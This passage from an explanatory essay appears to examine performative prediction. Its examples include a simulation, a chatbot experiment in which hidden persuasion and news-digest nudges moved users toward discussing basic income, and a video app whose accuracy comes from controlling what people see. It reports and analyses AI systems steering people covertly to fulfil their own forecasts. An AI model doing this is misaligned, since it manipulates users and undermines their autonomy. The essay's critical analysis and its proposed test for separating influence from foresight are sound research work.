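Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation of people changing their details to get a better decision from a classifier. They started with real data but modelled how people would respond. The results therefore show what could happen under their assumptions, but not how strongly real people would respond or whether users of a recommender would behave similarly.

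The chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues provides some evidence from real users. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. Three weeks later, the figure was 60 per cent, which would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace. The recommendations seem to have influenced what people discussed, but everyone received them, so there was no control group for this comparison. The results also don't show that people became easier to predict.

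### Why influence is not foresight

The video app can be right 90 per cent of the time about a woman who has no preference between the two videos. It succeeds because it controls what she sees, and a much less intelligent system with the same control could do as well. Similarly, a forecast that new employees would pay 3 per cent of their earnings into the pension plan was right for 65.1 per cent of those hired under the new default, but would have been right for only 4.4 per cent of the earlier group.

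Researchers could test for foresight by recording the predictor's forecasts and then stopping it from influencing the person on some randomly chosen occasions. If they did this with the video app by displaying both videos equally, the app's accuracy on those occasions would fall to 50 per cent. A predictor that could foresee what the person would do without its influence would still beat the baseline then.

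Influencing a person requires some knowledge of them. Someone who offers the woman £500 to read a sentence has to judge whether she wants the money and will keep her promise. This can be much easier than working out what she would have said without the offer. A system could therefore be very good at getting people to do what it has predicted, even if it is poor at forecasting what they do when left alone.
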